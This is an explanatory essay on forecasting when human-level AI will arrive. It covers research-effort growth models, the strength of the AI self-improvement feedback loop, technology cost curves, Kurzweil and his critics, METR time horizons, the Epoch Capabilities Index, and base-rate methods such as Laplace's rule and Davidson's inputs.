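The top row shows how much research effort steady growth would require, which is more than any human population could supply. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the country's population has grown less than threefold. Most of the rise therefore came from devoting a larger share of people and money to research, and that share cannot grow forever. World population will probably peak this century, after which population growth can't add to research effort either.

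If the number of researchers stays constant, technology improves 2.3-fold in 300 years. At the recent rate of 1.5 percent a year, it would improve 3.6-fold in 85 years. If the number of researchers shrinks by 1 percent a year, technology never gets much beyond 1.7 times its present level.

Slow progress therefore still adds up to a great deal over centuries in a field like chips, but it is doubtful that it does across the whole economy. The economy-wide figure is probably too pessimistic for a single young field, because it averages over many mature ones. Even after the total number of researchers stops growing, a single field can also recruit from others, as the chip industry did when it increased its research effort 18-fold.

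The AI field is recruiting much faster than that. Recent estimates suggest that staff numbers at the leading AI companies double or triple each year. If a field of 10,000 people tripled every year, it would exceed the world's population within 13 years. Recruitment can explain some of AI's recent progress, but it cannot continue at this pace for two decades.

### When machines do the research

Machines could remove the limit on the number of researchers. Suppose AI programs do all the research and run on a fixed stock of computers. If better software halves the computing power that each program needs, the same computers can run twice as many of them. The number of researchers, S, then grows in proportion to the level of the technology, A. Replacing S with a multiple of A in the equation gives a growth rate proportional to

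A^(λ + φ − 1)

If λ + φ is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate. Growth is then hyperbolic, as in the curves researchers once fitted to world population, but with software in place of people. If λ + φ is below 1, each improvement lowers the growth rate, even though machines do all the research.

Small differences in λ + φ have large effects. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If the sum is 1.2, each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and the efficiency curve reaches infinity in under eight years. If the sum is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, and the eleventh doubling takes four years.

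A forecaster can test whether λ + φ exceeds 1 without estimating λ and φ separately, because the sum exceeds 1 exactly when the ratio λ ÷ (1 − φ) does. This ratio is the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles once. If growth has been steady, the forecaster can roughly estimate the ratio by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort.

Based on the figures in Bloom and colleagues' study, the ratio of growth in results to growth in research effort is about 5 for chips, 0.9 for firms' sales, 0.3 for the whole economy and 0.14 for corn. Only the chip figure bears directly on the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because better chips can run more AI researchers. But even automated researchers would have to wait for factories to make the chips. Most of the debate is about software because improving it doesn't require a factory.

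### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

In September 2026, a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate without any increase in human researchers or computing power. They break the loop into three steps:

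1. More research effort makes AI software more efficient. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen to about a third each year. Research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of effort has brought about one doubling of efficiency.
2. More efficient software makes models more capable. The economists measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their estimate, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
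3. More capable models add to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on how much.

The strength of the third step is unknown, but they calculate that progress accelerates by itself only if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

They then compare this threshold with a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a company survey reported with a more recent model, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that were true and the earlier model had brought no benefit, productivity would have risen by only 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly ninefold gain.

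On this estimate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 50%, so the loop can't sustain acceleration alone. But if its strength stayed constant, it would multiply the long-run growth from additional people and computers by about 2.4.

The conclusion that AI is below the threshold depends heavily on uncertain estimates. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts progress in AI software at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, each doubling of effort would bring about two doublings of efficiency, and the threshold would drop to about 7 percent per point, below the estimated 9 percent. But effort may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

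The fourfold gain is probably too high as well. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and faster coding does not speed up every part of research. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4 percent per point, well below either threshold. The evidence therefore suggests that no self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but it does not rule out one starting within a few years, especially since the economists think each new point on the index now adds more to research than earlier points did.

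Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 were also cautious. Experts gave a median probability of 20 percent that the growth of effective computing power, which combines better software with more hardware, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was much bolder in May 2026, giving a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Even with such a system, progress would accelerate by itself only if λ + φ were above 1.

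### What AI companies report

Most evidence on how far AI has taken over AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company also found that human code review had become the bottleneck. Outsiders cannot check the company's figures, and lines of code measure effort more than results.

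Tests of research judgment come closer to what the equation requires. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This is also the company's own measurement.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes a test of whether models can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Their success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing results is useful, but the original researchers have already chosen the question and shown that it has an answer.

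### Computing power, experiments and delay

Better AI researchers may not help much if they spend their time waiting for experiments. Suppose coding takes 60 percent of a project's time. Making the coding ten times as fast would make the whole project only 2.2 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says its code-review bottleneck is an example.

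Computing power may be the bottleneck in AI research. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for the final training of its models. If each idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers who share the same computers may achieve little more than a thousand would. But if better researchers can choose more informative experiments, or learn from smaller ones, computing power limits progress much less. Cunningham and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far researchers can substitute for computing power and got inconclusive results.

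There is also evidence that many software improvements help mainly in large models. One study found that efficiency rose by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If this holds in general, AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers would eventually run out of improvements they could use. But the pattern may exist only because companies expected to have more computers every year and looked for methods suited to that growth. With a fixed stock, they might look for different methods.

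Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and then stalls. If a calculation already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, using the chip more fully can at most double the calculation's speed. Progress would then slow until AI learned to improve something else.

Even a strong feedback loop takes time to complete each cycle, so *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds to its model a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. If training and testing a new AI model takes six months, the loop can complete only two cycles a year.

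Revenue from better models can ease some of these limits by paying for more computers and data. But this depends on construction, power supply and public consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### AI in the rest of science

Outside AI, experiments often take much longer. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists delays that faster analysis does not remove: experiments fail and have to be repeated, equipment has waiting lists, and approvals for work on people, animals or dangerous microbes can take many months. Faster analysis also does not speed up cell growth. Training a scientist to work independently takes years, though AI might eventually shorten the training.

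In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) make a more radical objection. They describe a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists publish ever more but progress does not keep up. *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum post that republished the essay, summarises the causes they give as too many papers, poor software practices and incentives that reward the wrong work. AI could make all of these worse by making papers easier to produce.

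They doubt that additional machine output should count toward S in the equation at all. The recent surge in papers written with language models supports that doubt. There is less reason for doubt with machines that could choose questions and check their own results. One reader of the forum post objected that the essay is therefore not an answer to the AI leaders whose predictions it opens with.

Research on AI software may speed up even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about science in general. Programmers can often tell within hours whether a change makes a program faster, and a model can try thousands of changes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider acceleration more likely, at least at first, in "narrow" abilities such as programming and mathematics than in the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Human-level AI requires those broad abilities. A system that kept getting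 better at improving software could still lack the judgment or data to do a doctor's or a manager's job, so faster progress in programming would be weak evidence of when machines will be able to do virtually any cognitive task.

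## Performance curves of single technologies

A single technology is easier to measure than a whole field of science. Researchers can track the price per watt of solar panels or the number of transistors on a chip, and some of these records go back many decades. Many follow surprisingly regular curves, which forecasters extend to estimate when a technology will reach a given price or capability. Some forecasters now do the same for AI.

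### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now also use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = p₀ · e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the time in years, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost falls. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10 percent a year and halves every seven years.

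Wright's law is older and depends on production instead of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright described how aeroplanes became cheaper as factories built more of them. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he explained this by workers' growing experience and better tools, and considered only the manufacture of a fixed design. The formula is:

cost = a · x^(−b)

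Here x is the total number of units ever produced, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly experience lowers the cost. If b is 0.32, each doubling of total production lowers the cost by 20 percent.

The two laws agree as long as production grows exponentially. If total production grows by 30 percent a year and b is 0.32, the cost falls by 8 percent a year under both laws. But if factories stop expanding and make the same number of units every year, Moore's law predicts a 4,700-fold fall in cost over the next century, while Wright's law predicts a fall of less than threefold. Production can't grow exponentially for centuries, so the choice of law matters most for long forecasts.

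In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik compared these two laws and four others, using data on 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from only the data available at a past date and checking them against what happened. Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was a close second, according to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019).

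*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found an equally small difference. Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two laws usually made errors of similar size in the same direction. Past data therefore offer little help in choosing between them to forecast a future in which production levels off.

### How quickly forecasts lose accuracy

The most useful study for long-range forecasting measures how large the errors usually are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

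log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift, μ, is the usual yearly change. As in Roodman's model of world output, each shock has a lasting effect.

The two researchers collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Transistors became about 39 percent cheaper each year, solar panels about 10 percent and American milk about 2 percent. The 13 technologies they dropped included petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity. Their results therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving and don't help predict which new ones will improve. Experts have misjudged this before, forecasting for several decades that American nuclear power would cost about a third of what it did.

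For each test, they estimated the trend from six years of costs and forecast up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with time much as the model predicted. In its simplest form, the prediction is:

variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The error is measured in logarithms. K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of data behind the forecast. The first term in the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it grows with τ² because a small error in the yearly rate adds up every year.

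For solar panels, K is about 0.15. With 50 years of data, a forecast 10 years ahead has a variance of 0.0225 × (10 + 2), or 0.27. The standard deviation is therefore 0.52, which is a factor of e^0.52, or about 1.7. If the forecast is $1, the actual cost has about a two-in-three chance of lying between $0.60 and $1.70. For a forecast 200 years ahead from the same data, the variance is 0.0225 × (200 + 800), or 22.5, and the factor is about 115.

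| Years ahead | Typical error in cost | Typical error if the variance is twice as large | Typical error in timing, if the cost falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.1 | 5 years |
| 50 | factor of 4.5 | factor of 8 | 15 years |
| 100 | factor of 13 | factor of 39 | 26 years |
| 200 | factor of 115 | factor of 820 | 47 years |
| 300 | factor of 970 | factor of 17,000 | 69 years |

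The third column is closer to what Farmer and Lafond observed. Their squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Progress was also slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons.

The last column makes the curves look more useful. If a cost is 115 times too high but falls 10 percent a year, the difference disappears in 47 years. That delay would spoil a forecast of the decade in which a technology arrives, but not a forecast that it will arrive within centuries.

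All these figures assume that the process never changes. The tests covered only 20 years, so nobody has checked the formula over 100 or 200. Long-run price trends differ widely between technologies. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three for 150 years with no lasting trend, while the price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

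The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends such curves much further and uses them to predict when human-level AI will arrive. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that the rate of technological progress itself grows exponentially. In a short 2004 statement, *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, he attributes this growth to people using the more capable methods from one stage of progress to create the next.

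His best-known prediction from this law is that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade, so the first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the century. There is no agreed unit for measuring a "year of progress", so nobody can check whether the rate has doubled.

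Kurzweil's evidence on computing is more solid. In *The future of accelerating intelligence* (2002), he describes plotting 49 well-known computing machines from the past century. Computing power had grown exponentially since long before Moore's law, through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, for example, transistors took over. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next.

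To relate computing power to intelligence, he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion nerve cells with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. By his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. He expected engineers to find the necessary software largely by scanning the brain and working out its methods. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has repeatedly predicted that an AI will be able to do everything any human can by 2029. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, an event he calls the Singularity.

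The 2029 date looks much more plausible in November 2026 than it did in 2001. This month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that the new model had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, in 30 hours. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick as calling the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a looser term for human-level AI, and "jagged" means that the model is excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Anthropic's own safety report found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" when experts used the model for biology research.

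Kurzweil's wording, "everything that any human being can do", is also stricter than the definition of human-level AI used here, because it includes physical work and the abilities of the best humans. An AI could therefore do virtually any cognitive task in 2029 without fulfilling his prediction.

Even a successful forecast would only partly confirm his reasoning. He was right that cheap computing power would matter a great deal, but engineers built today's leading models by training them mainly on enormous amounts of text, not by copying a scanned brain.

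### Chosen milestones and physical ceilings

The physicist Theodore Modis, one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics, accuses him in *The Singularity Myth* (2005) of neglecting precise definitions, careful data checking and estimates of uncertainty. This criticism is strongest for Kurzweil's charts of the history of life and technology, in which milestones appear to come faster and faster. Someone who lists printing, the telephone and the computer for the last 600 years, but only stone tools and fire for the million years before, will find acceleration whatever the true pace was. Such lists favour recent events because people remember more about them and tend to consider them more important.

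Modis's own work has the same weakness. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* describes how he combined lists of milestones from thirteen sources, including himself, and fitted a logistic curve to them. He concluded that the pace of change had peaked around 1990. Twenty years after his original forecast, Modis claimed in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that events had confirmed it. An exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His logistic curve puts the next milestone around 2033, possibly a group of achievements that includes AI.

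This is a fairer test than most, because Modis published his forecast in advance. But someone still has to decide what counts as a milestone, and an admirer of Kurzweil could choose the smartphone or recent advances in machine learning. Modis's forecast also barely supports the view that AI will arrive late, since 2033 is only four years after 2029.

Modis also objects more generally that no real process grows exponentially forever. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argues that every real-world exponential curve is the early part of a logistic curve. He puts the "knee", the stage at which growth begins to look explosive, at no more than about 13 percent of the logistic curve's ceiling. A true exponential would be about 15 percent above the logistic curve at that point, so the difference would be starting to show. He concludes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that only about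 a tenfold increase remains after the knee.

The claim about ceilings is sound, but the tenfold limit doesn't follow from it. A curve that still looks exponential at 13 percent of its ceiling has about 7.7-fold growth left, while one at 0.001 percent looks equally exponential and has 100,000-fold growth left. The 13 percent figure so sets a minimum for the remaining growth but no maximum. An exponential curve also has no natural knee, because the apparent bend moves when the chart's scale changes.

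Computer chips have a more definite ceiling. The physicist Michio Kaku has pointed out that engineers will eventually be unable to make silicon transistors any smaller or faster. Kurzweil replied, according to Big Think, that chips are only the fifth technology in his chain and that another will replace them. On this view, each technology follows a logistic curve, but a series of them can keep the overall trend exponential.

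The history of computing supports Kurzweil so far. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved even faster than exponentially over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for spans of about 50 years. But four successful handovers from one computing technology to the next are a small sample, and Kurzweil chose computing because it had improved so much. When steam engines and piston-driven aircraft reached their limits, their replacements did not keep every measure of performance growing exponentially. The handovers in computing also depended on research effort that rose steeply for decades.

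### Sudden jumps

Smooth curves can also fail because a technology improves faster than expected. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for cases in which one event moved a technology far ahead of its trend. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention raised it by 300, the jump was worth 150 years. AI Impacts classed jumps of more than 100 years as large and jumps of between 10 and 100 years as moderate.

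AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends. Twenty had at least one moderate or large jump, and 15 had at least one large jump. Poor data or an unclear earlier trend could account for some of these jumps. Only ten events produced large jumps that clearly departed from the past trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also reports ten such events, but for 37 trends.

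Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example of a sudden jump in performance. According to Discover, early ones represented about 6,000 years of progress at the previous rate. Another large jump came in 1986 with the discovery of high-temperature superconductors, which lose all electrical resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors.

These figures must overstate how common large jumps are, because the researchers mostly chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. AI Impacts (2015) therefore treats the result as only a loose upper limit on the frequency of jumps among similar technologies. Ten clear cases in several centuries of records are a reason to expect most trends to continue from one decade to the next, but a forecast covering 200 or 300 years needs to allow for even rare jumps.

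The study is consistent with the much smoother curves of Farmer and Lafond, because cost records start only after people have begun to make a product and so leave out its first appearance. Before 1945, a forecaster could have carefully extrapolated the record for explosives and still had no reason to expect a weapon thousands of times as powerful. If human-level AI depends on an invention of that kind, today's curves could make it look much further away than it is.

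### METR's time horizons

The most widely discussed curve for AI measures the length of the tasks that models can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model would succeed half the time. The AI usually works several times faster than the person.

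OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The latest model in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, added in May 2026, is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

The trend is faster when measured from a later start date. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about 197 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table shows how long each trend would take to go from 16-hour tasks to longer ones, counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

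| Trend since | Growth per year | Time to reach one month of work | Time to reach one year of work | Time to reach a 40-year career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 3.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 2023 | 6.9-fold | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 4.4 years |
| 2024 | 17-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |

These doubling times come from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had raised some recent horizons by up to 20 percent, equal to only a month or two of progress at these rates.

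METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejects a logistic curve because progress has shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. A ceiling could still be near, since a logistic curve looks exponential in its early stage.

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty. They found that faster-improving technologies also fluctuate more, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly logarithmic rate of improvement. At the pace since 2019, that rate is 1.29, so K would be about 1.0. With seven years of data, a forecast five years ahead would typically be wrong by a factor of 19, or a little over two years of progress. The relation may not apply to AI, because it comes from the costs of chemicals, energy and hardware, none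 of which improved as fast.

A more immediate problem is that METR's current set contains relatively few tasks that the newest models can't do. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, researchers can tell that its horizon is long, but not whether it is 20 hours or 200. The measured curve may therefore flatten or become erratic even while the models keep improving at the same rate. METR is working on harder tests, but it has to find or create long tasks and establish how long they take a person.

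The process behind the trend may also be changing. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. That would be an example of the feedback Kurzweil describes. If this feedback grows stronger, the doubling time could fall below 89 days, but shortages of computing power or money could lengthen it again.

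### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many tests, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. The best models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year.

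This change is clearly a structural break. If the slower trend had continued, the best model would have scored about 144 in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, a score the earlier trend would have reached almost three years later. In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI looked for a similar break in four measures, including METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, and found one in several.

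Since the break, the index has been easy to predict over short periods. The trend up to June 2026 implied a score of 165.3 for a new leading model in early September, with a 90 percent range of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch gave it 167. For 12 November, the same trend implies 168.0, with a range of 164.5 to 174.1. These ranges allow for scatter around the trend line and uncertainty about its slope, but not for another change like the one in 2024, which would matter far more in a ten-year forecast.

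### Which point on the curve is human-level AI?

Even a perfectly extended curve can't give a date for human-level AI unless someone specifies which value on the curve corresponds to it. This translation problem hardly arises for solar panels, because the price of competing electricity sets the target. If a competing source costs a third as much as solar power, the price of solar power has to fall by two-thirds to match it, which takes 11 years if it falls 10 percent a year.

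The Epoch index has no comparable target. Two AI models set its scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and no score marks human-level performance. The trend reaches about 170 at the start of 2027. If human-level AI corresponds to 180, the trend reaches it in the autumn of 2027 at the current pace. If it corresponds to 300, the trend reaches it in 2036. At the slower pace from before the reasoning models, these dates would be 2028 and 2047.

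Kurzweil tried to solve this problem by estimating the brain's computing power. If the brain needs 1,000 times as much computing as he thought, the cost of computing must halve about ten more times to reach the required level, which takes about 20 years if it halves every two years. But a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right software to do anything intelligent, and his curve does not show when people will have it.

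Time horizons are measured in human working time, but METR gives several reasons why an AI that can do a year's work would not necessarily be able to do most jobs. The people METR times come to each task without background, like a new employee or a freelancer, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. Most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge, and AI performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

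Human-level AI must also do well outside programming. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some essential kind of work were 1,000 times shorter than for software but grew equally fast, it would reach software's current level after ten doublings. That would be a short delay, between 2.4 and 5.4 years at METR's fastest and slowest rates. If the field has no steady trend, or nobody has found a way to measure it, the software curve can't be used to estimate when AI will reach human level in that field.

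Reliability adds to the uncertainty. Few employers would accept a worker who failed half of all assignments, and a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability has a shorter horizon at 99 percent. METR expects the 99 percent horizon to follow a similar trend but has not measured it, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

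## How long declared scientific goals have taken

Forecasters can use a performance curve to predict when human-level AI will arrive only if they know which point on the curve counts as human level. They don't need to know this to use the record of declared goals, which shows how often people have reached scientific goals announced in advance and how long it took.

### Robert Boyle's wishes

In the 1660s the chemist Robert Boyle listed 24 things he hoped science would achieve. The Royal Society (2010) has published the full list. Boyle's list is a fairer sample than a list of famous inventions because he chose the items before anyone knew which would succeed. The table puts his wishes into modern words, with approximate dates.

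| Wish | Outcome | When and how |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Achieved | 1783 by balloon, 1903 by aeroplane |
| Staying and working under water | Achieved | 1940s, scuba gear |
| Growing things faster from seed | Achieved | 1840s, artificial fertiliser |
| Parabolic and hyperbolic lenses | Achieved | 1720s for mirrors, 20th century for lenses |
| Light and extremely hard armour | Achieved | 1970s, Kevlar vests |
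| Finding longitude reliably | Achieved | 1760s, John Harrison's sea watch |
| Pendulum timekeeping at sea and in watches | Achieved, but with springs | 1760s, the same watch |
| Drugs for pain, sleep, memory and imagination | Achieved | 1840s, anaesthetics, with many others later |
| Varnish that smells when rubbed | Achieved | 1960s, scratch and sniff |
| Longer life | Partly | Since the 19th century, longer average lives |
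| Recovering youth, or at least teeth and hair colour | Partly | 20th century, implants and dyes |
| Curing disease at a distance or by "transplantation" | Partly | 1890s, radiation; 1950s, organ transplants |
| "Gigantick" dimensions | Partly | No clear date |
| Turning one metal into another | Partly | 1941, gold from mercury, at enormous cost |
| Turning one species into another | Partly | 1970s, genetic engineering |
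| A ship that sails in any wind and cannot sink | Partly | Early 1800s, steamships, which still sink |
| Needing little sleep | Partly | 1930s, stronger stimulants |
| Pleasant dreams from drugs | Partly | 1950s, chemistry of hallucinogens |
| Great strength and agility | Partly | 1930s onwards, steroids |
| A perpetual light | Partly | 1879, Edison's electric bulb |
| Healing wounds at a distance | Not achieved | |
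| Living like a fish through training alone | Not achieved | |
| Malleable glass | Not achieved | |
| The alkahest, a liquid that dissolves anything | Not achieved | |

By this count, people have achieved nine of the wishes, partly achieved eleven and failed at four. The success rate after about 360 years is 38 percent if only full successes count, and 83 percent if partial ones count too. The blog post *A wishlist of scientific breakthroughs by Robert Boyle* is more generous and counts almost everything on the list as done.

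Much of the difference comes from differing interpretations of Boyle's wishes. In the Royal Society's *Robert Boyle’s astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010), the physiologist Jonathan Ashmore credits him with foreseeing cures by transplantation. But physicians of Boyle's time also used that word for moving a disease out of a patient and into an animal or plant, which nobody has managed. The wish for "Gigantick" dimensions is also vague. Nautilus' *Has Science Realized This 350-Year-Old Alchemist Wish List?* (2015) cites a planned skyscraper one kilometre high, outsized fruit and a photograph of the Earth from 3.7 billion miles away as examples of its fulfilment. It also accepts toughened glass as fulfilling the wish for malleable glass, although toughened glass resists blows and does not bend.

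Longer life is the hardest goal to judge. English life expectancy in Boyle's century was about 35 years, mainly because so many children died, while the world average in 2014 was 71.5. Science has succeeded if Boyle wanted people to live longer on average, but not if he wanted an elixir that stops ageing. He might have favoured partial credit, since in a second list, described by Ferlier (2018), he asked for public money for experiments and "Recompense for Approximations".

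The nine full successes took a median of about 180 years, or about 240 if only the aeroplane counts as achieving flight and only lenses count as achieving curved glass. Both figures depend on the starting date chosen for each goal. Ferlier points out that Boyle copied much of his list from one Francis Bacon had drawn up some forty years earlier. The legend of malleable glass goes back to ancient Rome.

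Few of these goals had anyone working on them continuously. Scratch and sniff came from researchers who were trying to make carbonless copy paper, so the wait for a scented varnish is weak evidence of how hard it was to make. A useful forecast has to distinguish the time people spent working on a goal from the time they only wished for it.

### Laplace's rule of succession

AI researchers have been working towards their goal since 1956, and a forecaster has to decide how much those decades without success should count against them. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for problems of this kind. Suppose that all you know about the sun is that it has risen on each of the past n days. Laplace assumed that it has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. The probability that it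 rises tomorrow is then

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule gives the same result as if you had seen two extra days before you began, one with a sunrise and one without. After three sunrises in three days, it gives an 80 percent chance of a sunrise the next day, whereas using the observed frequency alone would give 100 percent.

For AI, each year of research counts as a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After 64 failures, at the start of 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 percent chance over the 16 years to 2036.

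Davidson finds these figures too high because the calculation starts from an absurdly high estimate. Before any research has taken place, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have believed that in 1956. The decades of failure lower the estimate, but not enough to make up for where it started.

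The answer also depends on the length chosen for a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of success in the first decade is 91 percent with one-year trials, 83 percent with two-year trials, and 99 percent with one-month trials.

The same fault appears in the common argument that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. By this reasoning, a building that has stood for one month will probably stand for about one more, although everyone knows most buildings last for decades.

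### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method of learning from failure but lets the forecaster choose four inputs.

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1 in 2. Davidson's central value is 1 in 300.
- The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule uses one, and Davidson considers values from 0.5 to 1 reasonable.
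- The start date is when serious work began. Davidson mostly uses 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. He also gives some weight to about 2000, when enough computing power to run a human brain, by one estimate, first became affordable.
- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, a 1 percent increase in the total work that AI researchers have ever done, or a 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI systems.

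If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there have been n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

where v is the number of virtual successes. With N at 300 and v at 1, seventy failures lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. With v at 0.5, they lower it to 1 in 440.

People who never expected quick success should change their estimates little when it doesn't come. Davidson compares this to arriving in an unfamiliar country and seeing no rain for ten days. If you had expected rain every other day, your estimate of the daily chance falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 12. If you had expected rain once in 50 days, it falls only from 1 in 50 to 1 in 60. Similarly, the failure to build human-level AI since 1956 is good evidence against a forecast that it would take ten years, but weak evidence against a forecast of three hundred.

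The number of virtual successes matters most for forecasts of the distant future. With N at 300, the chance that human-level AI would still not exist after 300 years of effort is 50 percent with one virtual success and 58 percent with half a virtual success. After 10,000 years, the chances are 3 percent and 12 percent.

### Four reference classes

Nearly everything then depends on the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes.

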